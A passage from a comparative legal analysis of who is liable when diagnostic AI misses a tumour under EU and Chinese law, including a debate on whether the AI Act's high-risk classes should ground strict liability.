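| China: against the hospital, for poor care | Fault, injury and the link | Fault presumed in a few cases, such as hidden or forged records |

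In Europe the difficulty is proving that the software was defective. If the manufacturer stated that it finds 95 tumours in 100, one missed tumour proves little, because some misses are expected. The patient would need to show that the software was less safe than people are entitled to expect. For example, it might miss far more tumours in dense tissue, with no warning in the instructions. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over its test results, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the software did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The AI Act's rules on data and accuracy could eventually count as such rules, but they won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then the patient would have to find a breach of the older medical device rules.

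The patient must also prove that the delay made the outcome worse, since the software did not cause the cancer. If the manufacturer is in Shenzhen, the patient can sue the European importer.

The withdrawn AI Liability Directive might not have helped much in a claim against the hospital. Its preamble excluded cases where the AI only gave advice and a human then made the harmful decision, because a court can examine the human's conduct in the ordinary way. That describes this case, where the radiologist agreed with the software. The directive would have been more useful if the hospital had let the software clear scans on its own.

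In one respect, Chinese law is more generous to patients on paper than the European rule. Article 1223 of the Civil Code lets a patient harmed by a defective medical device claim against either the manufacturer or the hospital, and the hospital can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the manufacturer was responsible. Under a 2017 Supreme People's Court interpretation, a defendant who denies liability must prove that the device was not defective. But courts developed this approach with products like faulty implants in mind, and it is less certain whether they will treat a missed tumour as a defect.

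In practice, the dispute may centre on the doctor. Chen Bingshu and Wang Yue (2024), in *Regulatory and Governance Innovation for Medical AI*, report that regulators in most countries class medical AI as an aid and require a doctor to confirm its result and take legal responsibility. Liu Xieci and Zhang Biyu (2024), in *Attributing Liability for AI-Assisted Medical Torts*, criticise Chinese courts for still applying ordinary medical liability and failing to hold the party really responsible liable. They would keep the doctor in charge, but make claims easier to prove and count more companies as producers. Liu Ruishuang (2025), in *The Effect of AI on Liability Principles for Medical Harm*, thinks the old rules still work while the software has little influence on the diagnosis, but no longer work once it acts with enough autonomy to change what caused the injury. In those cases, Liu Ruishuang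 would give AI operators compliance duties of their own and judge the system against a standard of "reasonable AI".

### Should liability follow the risk classes?

The AI Act classes diagnostic software as high-risk. Xu Rongling (2025), in *Conflicts and Corrections in the Attribution Logic of Tort Liability Legislation for AI*, argues that making everyone who sells or runs a high-risk system strictly liable would confuse two branches of law. Administrative law controls dangers to the public, whereas tort law protects particular rights, and its rules differ according to what the victim has lost. Tort law does not give the same protection against bodily injury, a damaged reputation and a bad investment. If a system's risk class determined liability, those differences would count for less and nobody could be sure who had to pay.

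Xu Rongling accepts that some AI risks are too severe, too costly to investigate or too likely to escape lawsuits for tort law to handle well. Xu argues that regulators should handle these risks, and that the public interest should determine which risks go to regulators and which stay with tort law. Where necessary, courts could deal with a new kind of risk under a general clause. Xu also finds that the Chinese scholars' drafts lean towards the EU's risk classes without working out what this means for liability.

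The best reply is that tort law has long taken danger into account. A company that handles explosives pays for an accident even if it was careful, because care cannot remove the danger. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for its legal affairs committee, recommends a similar rule for high-risk AI, with a single responsible operator. Victims would not have to work out which of several companies had made the mistake, and the rule would be the same in every member state.

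That argument is good for surgical robots but much weaker for the whole high-risk class, which includes software that grades exams and ranks job applicants. The EU listed these uses largely because they affect people's rights and opportunities, and they have little in common with explosives. Hong Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, likewise argues that the label "high-risk" cannot justify strict liability by itself. Even Noto La Diega and Bezerra, who want strict liability, call the withdrawn directive's reliance on risk misplaced, because tort law applies after the risk has materialized.

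Risk classes can still help with proof. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer pays because its product was defective, and a breach of safety rules only helps the victim prove the defect. Xu Rongling's objection is much weaker against this arrangement, since the type of injury still determines whether the victim has a claim.

A Chinese proposal, *Updating the Law on AI Product Liability*, uses risk in a similarly limited way. Chinese manufacturers can escape liability if a defect was scientifically undetectable when they put the product on the market. Developers of AI that keeps learning could invoke this defence very often, so the proposal would restrict it according to the system's risk and require manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after sale. It would also presume causation in some cases and treat intangible software as a product. To keep the safety and liability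 rules consistent, it recommends drafting the AI law and revising the Product Quality Law at the same time.
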